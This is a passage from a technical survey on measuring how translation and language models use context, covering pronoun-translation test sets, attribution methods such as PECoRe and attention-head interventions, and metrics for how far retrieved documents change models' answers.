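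In another experiment, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt gave the systems the human translation up to the word before the pronoun and let them continue. The weaker system's accuracy rose from 47.8 to 72.2 per cent, while the stronger one's hardly changed, from 70.5 to 71.1. This is strong evidence that the human-written beginning accounts for the difference between the two kinds of score, because the weaker system produces the right pronoun far more often after human text than after its own.

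The researchers suspect that many web translations were produced by machines that translated one sentence at a time. In an example from their training data, an advertisement for a villa continues with *Es wurde vom jetzigen Besitzer gebaut* ("It was built by the current owner"), although *Villa* is feminine. A system trained on such documents might learn to assign *es* a higher probability after text that reads like machine translation, including its own. This would explain the effect of the human-written beginning, but nobody has tested the explanation.

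### Searching the output for one word

Wicks and Post designed ctxPro for this kind of evaluation from the start. Its rule, that the expected word must appear in the output as a whole word, doesn't need probabilities, so they could apply it to DeepL with and without up to five sentences of context:

| What the context has to settle | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, German | 48.1% | 73.3% |
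| Form of address, German | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| Case of a noun without a verb, Russian | 34.6% | 48.3% |
| Verb for an English auxiliary, French | 1.3% | 32.2% |
| Verb for an English auxiliary, Spanish | 3.3% | 52.0% |

Auxiliaries illustrate an advantage of testing what a model writes over using contrastive tests. In "I just figured you need to know. And now you do", the French translation of "do" needs a form of *savoir* ("to know"). A model choosing between two candidates would get half of such items right by guessing, but one that has to find the verb itself almost never succeeds without context.

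But the rule also rejects good translations. *Et maintenant, tu es au courant* ("And now you're informed") would be fine in that dialogue but doesn't contain the expected *sais*. A pronoun may also differ from the reference because the model translated the noun differently. If it writes *Gardine* for "curtain" where the reference has *Vorhang*, then *sie* is right, but the rule marks it wrong. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human judges disagreed substantially with metrics that compare pronouns with a reference, often because another pronoun was equally valid. The rule can also accept a bad translation, when the expected pronoun appears in the output but refers to something else.

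These errors make the absolute scores unreliable, and DeepL's true accuracy on French auxiliaries is probably above 32.2 per cent. Comparisons between systems are more reliable. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt don't expect the errors to favour any one system, and their spot checks suggested that the large differences were real.

Contrastive scoring is still useful for some measurements that generation can't easily provide. Maka and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that pass information between words) help the model use context. They calculated how a small change in each head's attention would affect the difference in probability between the right and wrong words. Checking whether a word appears in the generated text gives only a yes or no, so it can't detect such small changes.

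### Asking a chat model to choose

Many commercial chat models don't reveal the probabilities they assign to a given text, which rules out both information gain and ordinary contrastive scoring. Researchers often ask the model to choose instead. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that this tests a different ability, making judgements about language. They compared the two methods on models whose probabilities they could read and found that the answers to questions were generally the poorer measure of linguistic knowledge. The answers also became less consistent with the probabilities as the question moved further from simple next-word prediction. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues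 that such extra demands put small models at a particular disadvantage.

Models are hard to compare when some are scored by probability and others are asked to choose an answer. In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) tested whether models understand what a sentence implies. After "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", for instance, a model should find it more plausible that helping Emma is the harder task. They scored open models by probability but asked GPT-5 to choose between A and B, with the order randomised. GPT-5 got most constructions right, while open models with 70 billion parameters still struggled with some. The researchers worded the prompt to avoid giving GPT-5 an advantage, but it could still compare the two options directly. It may also have helped that a GPT-5 chat model wrote the test sentences.

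### A study of both choosing and translating

Ataee and colleagues had 12 language models do both tasks with Bawden and colleagues' English–French items. For the translation task, the models received both English sentences and the French translation of the first, and had to translate the second.

To detect a preference for one position, the researchers presented every choice twice, with the correct translation first and then second. If *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the accuracies in the two orders, their inconsistency score is:

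$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{|a_1 - a_2|}{a_1 + a_2}$$

When prompted to reason, Llama 3.2 scored 50 per cent on pronouns with an inconsistency of 0.98. It must have been right about 99 per cent of the time in one order and 1 per cent in the other, so it almost always picked the same position. Stronger models can have this problem too. With one prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, GPT-4o scored 80 per cent on the development items with an inconsistency of 0.22, which works out at about 98 per cent in one order and 62 per cent in the other. With the reasoning prompt, its inconsistency was only 0.01.

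On the test items, GPT-4o with reasoning was the best model for both pronouns (97 per cent) and word choice (96 per cent). Its pronoun score isn't directly comparable with the 64 per cent for NLLB-200, because the researchers had NLLB-200 translate the sentence and counted whichever option was more similar to the result, rather than having it choose between the options.

The table compares the effect of reasoning on the two tasks for pronouns. Accuracy is for the 100 test items, and BLEU and COMET are for all 200 items:

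| Model | Accuracy in choosing, without → with reasoning | BLEU of its translations | COMET of its translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% → 97% | 49 → 54 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 95% → 88% | 49 → 53 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% → 84% | 45 → 49 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Phi-4 | 92% → 87% | 43 → 49 | 0.88 → 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 80% → 81% | 35 → 39 | 0.87 → 0.84 |

Reasoning raised the BLEU score of all five models but made three of them worse at choosing the right answer. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since Phi-4 got better at choosing on the 100 development items. But GPT-4 got worse on both halves, so its ability to choose doesn't seem to reliably show how reasoning affects its translations. None of the 12 models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may behave differently.

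The study doesn't measure how often the models wrote the right pronoun, because BLEU and COMET score the whole sentence. The researchers think this is adequate for short sentences with many pronouns, but a higher BLEU score could also come from other words that match the reference. They have published the translations, so somebody could count the correct pronouns. Searching for the expected word wouldn't be enough, because *le* and *la* are also the French words for "the".

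## How can one tell which part of the context did the work?

Information gain is one number for the whole context, and a contrastive item is only passed or failed, so neither shows which part of the context the model used. In the dialogue about the locked door, the German context contains both *Tür* and *Sie*, the translation of "It" in "It won't open". A model that connects "it" with the door and a model that copies the last pronoun will both pass the item and raise the probability of *sie* in the next sentence, perhaps by the same amount.

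To find out which words mattered, researchers can edit one part of the context and see whether the output changes. They can also leave the context unchanged and use an attribution method, which scores each input word's influence on a given output word.

### Changing only the antecedent

In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae edited the context given to nine large language models. Eight were the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2 and of TowerBase, TowerInstruct and ALMA, which are Llama-2 models trained further on multilingual or translated text. The ninth was EuroLLM, which has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 35 languages. Each model received the five preceding sentence pairs in its prompt.

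On English–German TED talks, replacing these sentences with five from another talk lowered EuroLLM's BLEU score from 30.8 to 28.8, close to the 28.6 it scored without context. So EuroLLM's improvement depended on having the right document. Random tokens lowered its score only slightly further, to 27.9, but lowered the smaller Llama-2's from 22.0 to 1.5. Mohammed and Niculae associate robustness to random tokens with poor use of context. This seems doubtful, because a model that recognises nonsense and ignores it would also be robust.

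For pronouns they made a much narrower edit. They took ContraPro items with the noun one to five sentences back and replaced only that noun, choosing a random word of the same part of speech but another gender. The table shows how often some of the models wrote the expected German pronoun, in per cent:

| Model | No context | Random tokens | Antecedent's gender changed | True context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
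| Small translation model | 41.7 | 32.6 | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 29.7 | 24.5 | 21.8 | 29.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 7.6 | 3.0 | 25.5 | 31.1 |
| ALMA 13B | 24.6 | 5.7 | 29.7 | 35.5 |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 30.8 | 21.8 | 27.8 | 32.2 |

Changing the noun's gender lowered the nine language models' scores by 4 to 8 points in German and 7 to 11 in French. The study treats a lower score as a sign that the model uses the noun, so it presumably still counts the original pronoun as correct. If so, a model that always chose the pronoun matching the new noun would score zero, and these drops are small by comparison. In most of the cases where a model had the pronoun right, the noun's gender doesn't seem to have determined its choice.

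The edit is imperfect, however. An automatic tool picked out the nouns, and it makes mistakes. Other words, such as a later pronoun, can still show the old gender. A random noun may also make no sense in its sentence. If "bat" became "railway station", the context would describe a railway station flying past a lamp, and a model might reasonably give it less weight. The synonym swap by Stojanovski and colleagues avoided this problem, but it works only for nouns with a synonym of another gender.

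The contrastive scores from the same experiment are harder to interpret. The small model scored 60.4 per cent in German with either noun. In French, four of the nine language models scored below 15 per cent with the true context. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so scores this low suggest a systematic problem with the scoring.

### One translation, two sources

We can also keep the translation and see which input it fits better, instead of editing the context and generating a new translation. Vamvas and Sennrich proposed this in another 2021 paper, *Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT*. The system under test first translates the original sentence. A second model, the evaluator, then scores how well that translation fits altered versions of the source that make the ambiguous word clear.

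Suppose a character who wants to shoot something says "Hand me that bow", and the system writes *Passe-moi cet arc*. The evaluator might give this translation a log-probability of −9 bits for the source "Hand me that archery bow" and −16 bits for "Hand me that gift bow" (the numbers are invented). The translation counts as correct because it fits the right meaning better:

$$\log P_E(\hat{y} \mid x_{\text{right}}) > \log P_E(\hat{y} \mid x_{\text{wrong}})$$

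Here *ŷ* is the system's own translation and *P<sub>E</sub>* the evaluator's probability. The method combines the two families of measurement. It scores one target under two inputs, as information gain does, so how common the target is has little effect, and it compares a right alternative with a wrong one, as a contrastive item does. It also avoids testing sentences that the system would never write, and it works for commercial systems whose probabilities aren't available.

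The method can detect only distinctions that the translation expresses. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) used it to measure gender bias in translation from English into Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, with a version of NLLB-200 as the evaluator. The paper reports less bias in models trained on several translations of each sentence. But all its accuracies for Swahili are between 49.2 and 52.9 per cent, perhaps because Swahili has no masculine and feminine forms for the evaluator to recognise.

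A separate evaluator shows what the translation means, but not how the system arrived at it. To learn what the system relied on, we have to change its input and compare the probabilities it assigns.

### Which words do translators use?

We also need to know which words a model should rely on. In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) asked 20 professional English–French translators to choose between two versions of a sentence, such as one with *il* and one with *elle*, and to highlight the words that helped them decide. The resulting dataset, SCAT (Supporting Context for Ambiguous Translations), has about 14,000 annotated pronoun examples from the French set by Lopes and colleagues.

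The translators chose correctly in 78.4 per cent of cases without context, in 93.0 per cent with the preceding French sentence, and in 95.9 per cent with five preceding sentences in both languages. They highlighted the antecedent more than any other kind of word. They highlighted it about three times as often in French as in English, presumably because only the French noun shows its gender.

The translators agreed much more on the answer than on which words supported it. Any two translators gave the same answer 91 per cent of the time, but the overlap between their highlighted words averaged only 0.52, measured by F1 (1 would be a perfect match). Some of this disagreement arose because the instructions told them to mark only the most important words when several would have been enough. Still, we can't expect a model to match one translator's choices closely when other translators don't.

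Yin and colleagues then masked parts of the context and measured contrastive accuracy. One of their models had ordinary training. They trained another further, with a penalty for attention outside the highlighted words.

| What they masked | Ordinary model | Model trained on the highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5 | 86.7 |
| The highlighted words | 75.1 | 55.0 |
| A random tenth of the context words | 76.0 | 80.4 |
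| The whole context | 65.3 | 68.7 |

For the ordinary model, losing the highlighted words was hardly worse than losing random ones, and the researchers conclude that it doesn't use the relevant context. But the comparison is uneven, because the translators highlighted about one word per example, while the random losses were a tenth of ten subtitle sentences, or perhaps eight words. Each highlighted word therefore probably matters a good deal more to the ordinary model than the two similar scores suggest.

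The other model clearly depends on the highlighted words. Without them it scored 55.0 per cent, which is close to guessing. It scored higher with no context, so the remaining context may have misled it.

Yin and colleagues caution that their translators were choosing between translations, not writing them. Somebody who is translating may look more at the English.

### PECoRe: from output words back to context words

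SCAT starts with a pronoun that somebody already knows to be ambiguous. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted a method that also finds the context-dependent words by itself. Their method is called PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance). For the bat sentence it would work like this:

1. The model translates the sentence with its context and writes *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen*.
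2. The same model scores this translation again without the context. At each word we now have two probability distributions over the vocabulary, one with context and one without.
3. A measure such as KL divergence gives the size of the shift at each word. The seven values might be 0.90, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.04 nats (invented numbers).
4. PECoRe selects the words whose shift is more than one standard deviation above the sentence's average. Here the threshold is about 0.5 nats, so it selects only *Sie*.
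5. For each selected word, it computes how strongly the shift would respond to a small change in the model's representation of each context word. This is the size of a gradient.
6. It selects the context words with unusually large gradients, ideally *Fledermaus*, and returns them together with *Sie*.

Since the threshold depends on the sentence, PECoRe will usually select at least one word even when the context hardly matters. The size of the shift is therefore worth checking too.

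Sarti and colleagues tested the method on three English–French models. They compared its selections with human labels on 250 carefully checked SCAT examples and on the 400 pronoun and word-choice items by Bawden and colleagues. For the first half of the method, finding the context-dependent output words, they tried four measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Match with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
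| P-CXMI | Log-probability of the written word, with and without context | Good where the model needed the context, weaker on the full sets |
| Likelihood ratio | P(with) / [P(with) + P(without)] for the written word | Same pattern |
| KL divergence | The two whole distributions | As good or better |
| Context saliency | Share of the total gradient that falls on the context | Poor |

P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio always rank words in the same order, because both depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities. They can still select different words, since the threshold depends on the scale.

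KL divergence probably has an advantage because it also measures changes in the probabilities of words the model didn't write. The weak result for saliency is a reason for caution about figures such as the share of attribution that goes to the whole context, which Mohammed and Niculae reported for their small translation models. A large share doesn't show that a particular word depends on the context.

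The first two measures did worse on the full sets partly because the models often didn't need the context. The larger of the two bilingual models wrote the right pronoun in 83 per cent of the SCAT examples, but it was right with context and wrong without it in only 58 per cent. The human labels are also incomplete, because the annotators marked only gender. PECoRe often selected a polite *votre* or a familiar *toi* that does depend on earlier sentences, and this counted as an error.

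Gradients were the most dependable method for the second half, finding the responsible context words. Attention weights did well if the researchers picked the best attention head for each dataset, but this advantage shrank most when PECoRe itself identified the output words. All the methods' results varied a lot from one example to the next.

PECoRe is perhaps most useful for finding errors that nobody thought to test for. Sarti and colleagues ran it on translations of Wikipedia sentences. In one passage, a crowd of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The model correctly wrote *ils* for the pair without context but changed it to *elles* with context, and PECoRe traced the change to the market women. In another, the model turned the rugby score "26-00" into *26:00*, which PECoRe traced to a kick-off time of 10:00 in the previous sentence. An ordinary gain would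 also have flagged these words, but it wouldn't have shown which part of the context caused the errors.

Two later papers apply PECoRe to language models that answer questions from documents. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) uses it to find which parts of the retrieved documents contributed to each part of an answer. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses its scores to choose which passages to give a small model, Phi-3-mini. Both methods need access to the model's internals.

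### Changing what an attention head looks at

A more direct experiment is to change the attention weights in a model and see how the output changes. At each step, an attention head gives the words available to it weights that add up to one, and it passes on information from each word in proportion to its weight.

In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) forced one attention head at a time in two translation models to give either 1 or 99 per cent of its attention to a chosen word, such as the antecedent. For the most influential head in their English–German models, setting the attention to 1 per cent lowered contrastive accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and setting it to 99 per cent raised accuracy by more than 5. Several other heads attended strongly to the English pronoun when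 the model predicted the German one, but only two of them affected accuracy when altered.

Large language models have too many heads to test them all this way. With ten word relations to try for each head, EuroLLM 9B would need 13,440 runs through the test set. In their 2026 study, Maka and colleagues therefore used a gradient to decide which heads to test. For each item that the model gets wrong, they take the lead of the strongest wrong word over the right one:

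$$L = \max\left(0, \; \max_i P(\text{wrong}_i) - P(\text{right})\right)$$

They then calculate how much *L* would fall if the head gave the chosen word slightly more attention, and average over the items. They run the real test on the highest-scoring 3 per cent of combinations of head and word, forcing the head to give that word 99 per cent of its attention.

Altering the heads did change contrastive accuracy. EuroLLM 1.7B, with one preceding sentence, scored 83.1 per cent on ContraPro. The table shows the change in percentage points for three heads, first with forced attention and then after training that adjusted only the head's layer to attend to the same word:

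| Head | Where it looks when the model predicts the German pronoun | Forced | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19-4 | German antecedent | +2.84 | +2.72 |
| 18-6 | German antecedent | +3.00 | +2.25 |
| 21-15 | English pronoun | +3.58 | +1.00 |

With about 12,000 items, these improvements are too large to be chance, and BLEU hardly changed. The improvements show that the model had not been making full use of the antecedent, although no single head made a dramatic difference.

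The largest improvement from forcing attention came from attending to the English pronoun, which has no gender in this case. Earlier layers may already have copied information about the bat into the model's representation of "it". If so, the information a head uses may not have originated in the word it attends to.

High attention again didn't reliably show that a head affected accuracy. Head 14-9 in the same model attends strongly to the English pronoun, but increasing or reducing that attention didn't significantly change accuracy. The researchers suspect other heads do the same job. For formality and inflection, none of the changes to attention had a significant effect, possibly because the data for these two didn't mark the relevant context words.

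### When attribution methods disagree

Redundant words cause the same difficulty as redundant heads. In the dialogue about the door, suppose the model gives *sie* these probabilities in "Is it locked?" (the numbers are invented):

| German context | Probability of *sie* |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.80 |
| Without *Tür* and its article | 0.78 |
| Without the earlier *Sie* | 0.76 |
| Without either | 0.20 |

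Removing one word at a time would make both words seem unimportant, with effects of 0.02 and 0.04, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.60. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution* notes that the most faithful approach would be to remove every possible combination of context elements, but even 20 sentences have more than a million combinations. *ContextCite* (2024) poses the same problem for a language model's whole response, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

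Researchers use shortcuts that measure different things, and the results often conflict. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that two methods can give very different scores to the words of the same text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. It argues that such a disagreement is evidence about the methods only if they explain the same output, use the same baseline and change the input in the same way. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a word's representation, while deletion measures the effect of removing the word, so their scores can differ without either being wrong.

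Mohammed and Niculae therefore used two methods, one that traces contributions through a model's layers and one that deletes parts of the input. Both methods gave the antecedent the smallest share in EuroLLM and TowerInstruct 7B, the two best translators of the five models analysed. The agreement between such different methods makes the finding more convincing.

Sarti and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it matches the words people would pick, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. PECoRe's tests measure plausibility, so a faithful explanation might score poorly if the model relied on a word that human annotators wouldn't pick.

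Even when an answer is faithfully attributed to the right word, the model may have drawn the wrong inference from it. Sarti and colleagues gave Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, a text about a fictional church built in 1877 and asked how old the church was. PECoRe traced part of the answer to "1877", the relevant date. But the model answered 143 years, which would have been correct in 2020, three years before the study.

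## What if the model already knows the answer?

In pronoun translation, a model can't know the right answer in advance. "It won't open" needs *sie* in one dialogue and *er* in another, and only the context shows which is correct. But a factual question like "What is the capital of Slovenia?" has the same answer whatever document comes with it, and a large language model has probably seen that answer many times in training. If it answers "Ljubljana" after receiving an article about Slovenia, it may have used the article or remembered the fact.

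A small information gain is just as ambiguous, because a model that already knows the answer can gain little even if it uses the document perfectly. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 without the document, the gain is at most 0.105 nats, since a probability can't exceed 1.

The problem affects retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and adds them to the model's prompt. In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) point out that an answer can overlap with the documents because the model produced the same claims from memory. They therefore remove one claim at a time from the documents and record how far the probability of the answer falls. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 wrote the answers in their study, but they used smaller open models to calculate the probabilities. The score therefore shows which claims make the answer more probable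 for the smaller model, and the model that wrote the answer may have relied on different claims.

### The gain from a document

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply the pointwise gain (P-CXMI) to question answering, with the question as the source and the correct answer as the target. They call the result the contextual log-likelihood gain, and the difference between two documents' gains the contextual relative utility.

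They tested six models on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with evidence documents. For each question they also made an altered document, in which a language model had replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, and took an unrelated document from another question. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two columns give the percentage of questions for which the correct answer was more probable with the original document than with the other one (the study has no such figures for two of the models):

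| Model | No document | Original | Altered | Unrelated | Original beats altered | Original beats unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8 | 88.8 | 35.8 | 57.9 | 83.9 | 76.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 83.3 | 34.0 | 51.6 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1 | 84.5 | 31.4 | 46.5 | 89.5 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9 | 90.6 | 40.6 | 72.7 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 85.6 | 33.2 | 48.8 | 82.6 | 74.5 |
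| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5 | 81.5 | 30.1 | 29.3 | 83.3 | 80.6 |

Llama 3 8B answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly with the original document and 70.8 per cent without it, so the document contributed at least 18 points. With the altered document, accuracy was 35 points lower than with no document, so the model changed at least 49 per cent of its correct answers. We still can't tell whether it used the original document on questions it could already answer, because its answer would have been the same either way.

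For about a quarter of the questions, the correct answer was no more probable with the right document than with an unrelated one. One likely reason is that the model was already almost certain of many answers, so small accidental differences decided the comparison. The altered document was easier to tell apart from the right one, presumably because it contains a competing answer.

The models' stated confidence could not replace the computed gain, because it was higher with the original document than with the altered one in only about 20 per cent of cases. Random scores would do better, so the models probably gave both documents the same score much of the time.

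### Dividing by the uncertainty there was to remove

If the prior limits how large the gain can be, we can divide the gain by that limit. Barak Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, calls the result normalised context utilisation (NCU):

$$\text{NCU} = \max\left[0, \; \min\left(1, \; \frac{S_{prior} - S_{post}}{S_{prior} + \epsilon}\right)\right]$$

*S<sub>prior</sub>* is the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer without the document, and *S<sub>post</sub>* is the same quantity with the document. A small constant ε, such as 0.00001, prevents division by zero. If the average log-probability rises from −2.0 to −0.5, the uncertainty falls from 2.0 to 0.5, and NCU is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, which means the document has removed three-quarters of the uncertainty.

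The ratio becomes unstable when there was hardly any uncertainty to begin with. In these invented examples, the last two documents do the same small amount of harm:

| Log-probability without the document | With the document | Gain | Ratio before clipping | NCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2.0 | −2.05 | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0 |
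| −0.001 | −0.051 | −0.05 | −49.5 | 0 |

Clipping the ratio to between 0 and 1 keeps such cases from dominating the average, but it also gives a harmful document the same score as a useless one.

The study compared four models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. "Original" means a document that contains the correct answer, and "contradicting" means the same document with a made-up name in place of the answer. The three columns of percentages show how often the correct answer had a probability per token above 5 per cent:

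| Model | No document | Original | Contradicting | NCU | Average before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.6% | 95.9% | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.9% | 92.3% | 33.1% | 0.864 | −74 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.9% | 91.8% | 42.5% | 0.868 | −21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 90.1% | 47.1% | 0.777 | −7,779 |

The figure of −7,779 is an artefact of dividing by a number close to zero, as Or notes. If the model is completely certain beforehand and loses one nat, the ratio is −100,000, so a few such questions can outweigh the rest. Even so, GPT-4o-mini lost confidence in the correct answer more often than the smallest Qwen model did, in 9.8 per cent of cases against 3.8.

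NCU is nearly the same for the three Qwen models, which is reasonable evidence that a larger model doesn't extract short facts any better. The claim that GPT-4o-mini overrode the document in 47.1 per cent of conflicts is weaker. It appears to rest on the 5 per cent threshold, which would count a model as overriding the document if it gave the remembered answer a probability of 6 per cent and the document's answer 90 per cent. The contradictions were also random names, which a capable model might recognise as fake.

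The instructions in the prompt can also distort a comparison with and without documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a model was about six percentage points more accurate with no documents than with retrieved ones. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents, but "Not enough information" with documents that didn't mention the team. With unrelated passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The prompt had told it to answer only from the context. That instruction makes no sense when there is no context, so the two conditions also differed in their instructions. A low score with documents therefore reflects the model following instructions more than a lack of knowledge.

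### Persuasion and susceptibility

We can measure how far a document moves the model's answers instead of scoring the correct answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) defines the persuasion score of a context for a question as the KL divergence between the model's prediction after that context and its prediction averaged over many contexts. This average can differ from the model's prediction with no context. A question's susceptibility score is its average persuasion score over the contexts, which equals the mutual information between context and answer under the model.

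Take the sentence "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", one of the study's own examples. Suppose that it changes a model's answers like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Ljubljana | Oz | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over contexts | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| After the sentence about Oz | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The persuasion score is 0.97 nats, although the sentence is false.

Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals. Contexts that mentioned the person or place in the question were significantly more persuasive than others for 95 to 100 per cent of the open questions and 83 to 100 per cent of the yes–no questions, depending on the model. In one model they studied more closely, names common in the training data had lower susceptibility, which fits the idea that context is less likely to override a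 well-learned fact.

A high persuasion score doesn't always mean that the model adopted the document's answer. For 59 per cent of open questions, the researchers found that contexts that changed the model's answer to theirs scored significantly higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged. The same was true for only 34 per cent of yes–no questions.

### Documents that contradict memory

The contrastive version of these measures uses a document that contradicts what the model remembers. The two candidates are the document's answer and the remembered answer, and the model passes if it gives the document's. Earlier studies reported the memorisation ratio, the share of such items on which the model keeps its remembered answer.

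When a document contradicts the model's prior, the log-odds identity implies that the document must outweigh that prior to change the answer. In the example above, Oz starts 4.50 nats behind Ljubljana and ends 0.54 nats behind. The sentence shifts the log-odds by almost 4 nats, but the model still answers "Ljubljana" and fails. Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is used for. A company that has just changed its refund policy wants the model to follow the new document, but a reader with a false document is better off if the model ignores it.

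These tests measure how readily a model follows a text that contradicts its memory. They can't show whether it uses a text that agrees with its memory, since both then lead to the same answer. A model might follow every contradicting text and still answer from memory when the two agree. Du and colleagues object that such tests cover only texts chosen to contradict the model's knowledge, and that a single ratio hides differences between questions and between texts.

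Questions about invented people avoid the ambiguity, because no model can have memorised the answers. Half of the names in the study by Du and colleagues were invented. But a model may behave differently when the question is about facts it knows.

### Three kinds of document in one benchmark

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with three kinds of context. Gold contexts support the correct answer, conflicting ones contradict the model's memory, and irrelevant ones don't help with the question. For gold and conflicting contexts, the model scores a point if it gives the answer the context supports. For irrelevant ones, it scores a point if it keeps the answer it gave without context, even if that answer was wrong.

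The benchmark uses three datasets. CounterFact consists of single-sentence facts that models usually know, NQ of real questions with Wikipedia passages, and DRUID of claims to check against evidence from the internet. The table shows the CounterFact scores of seven of the 11 models, in per cent. The default prompt contained only the text to complete, and the researchers also searched for a better prompt for each model:

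| Model | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Conflicting, better prompt | Irrelevant, better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 96.4 | 81.0 | 96.4 | 81.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100.0 | 56.5 | 91.5 | 99.6 | 86.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.9 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 100.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 99.4 | 4.9 | 92.6 | 95.3 | 69.1 |
| Command A | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.1 | 92.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.4 | 2.6 | 92.4 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
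| GPT-4.1 | 99.3 | 25.7 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 94.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini's near-perfect score on gold contexts is almost no evidence that it uses context, because with the same prompt it followed only 2.6 per cent of the conflicting contexts. A different prompt raised that figure to 100 per cent. The model could evidently read the contexts under either prompt, and the wording of the prompt determined whether it would repeat a false statement. By contrast, Command A, a model specialised for RAG, followed every conflicting context but also changed its answer after nearly every irrelevant one.

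The researchers also compared seven techniques for making models use context better, and none did well on all three kinds of context. For Pythia on CounterFact, suppressing the attention heads that draw on memory raised the score on conflicting contexts from 56.5 to 89.7 but lowered the score on irrelevant ones from 91.5 to 62.4. Adaptive contrastive decoding, which blends the model's predictions with and without the context, raised the irrelevant score to 96.0 but lowered the conflicting score to 9.7. On NQ and DRUID, the techniques' gains and losses nearly cancelled out on average.

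Improvements on CounterFact also did not carry over to NQ, where GPT-4.1's conflicting score was 54.2 with the default prompt and 49.2 with the alternative. But the NQ scores are also flawed, because some of the passages labelled irrelevant probably contain the correct answer. For 14 per cent of these passages, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after seeing them.

### How training changes which documents a model follows

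Whether a model follows a document depends partly on how the document is written. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* traces when this dependence arises in Llama and OLMo 2 models. At each stage of fine-tuning, it measures how well a feature such as fluency predicts whether the model will give the document's answer.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, made all four models prefer documents that are short, fluent and worded like the question. These preferences grew without any improvement in accuracy, so the models had apparently not become better at judging documents.

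The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. It undid the preferences in Llama 3.2 1B but strengthened the one for similar wording in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers attribute this difference to the training data. In the larger model's data, the better responses had an average similarity score of 0.192 and the worse ones 0.161, while in the smaller model's data the averages were nearly equal (0.158 and 0.150). The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The pattern was also less consistent on fact-checking. Still, the results mean that two models could get different scores on contradicting documents because of the documents' style.

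### Testing the same questions with and without the evidence

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, argues that none of the usual scores can identify evidence use by itself. The quantity of interest is the fraction of the possible benefit that a model actually obtains:

$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{no}}{S_{oracle} - S_{no}}$$

*S<sub>no</sub>* is the model's score with no evidence, *S<sub>oracle</sub>* is its score when it receives only the passages that support the answer, and *S<sub>c</sub>* is its score in the condition under test. This measure uses *S<sub>oracle</sub>* as its upper reference point, whereas NCU uses complete certainty.

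The argument proceeds by counterexample:

- Accuracy is not enough. Two models may both score 0.60 with documents, but one scored 0.10 without them and the other 0.50.
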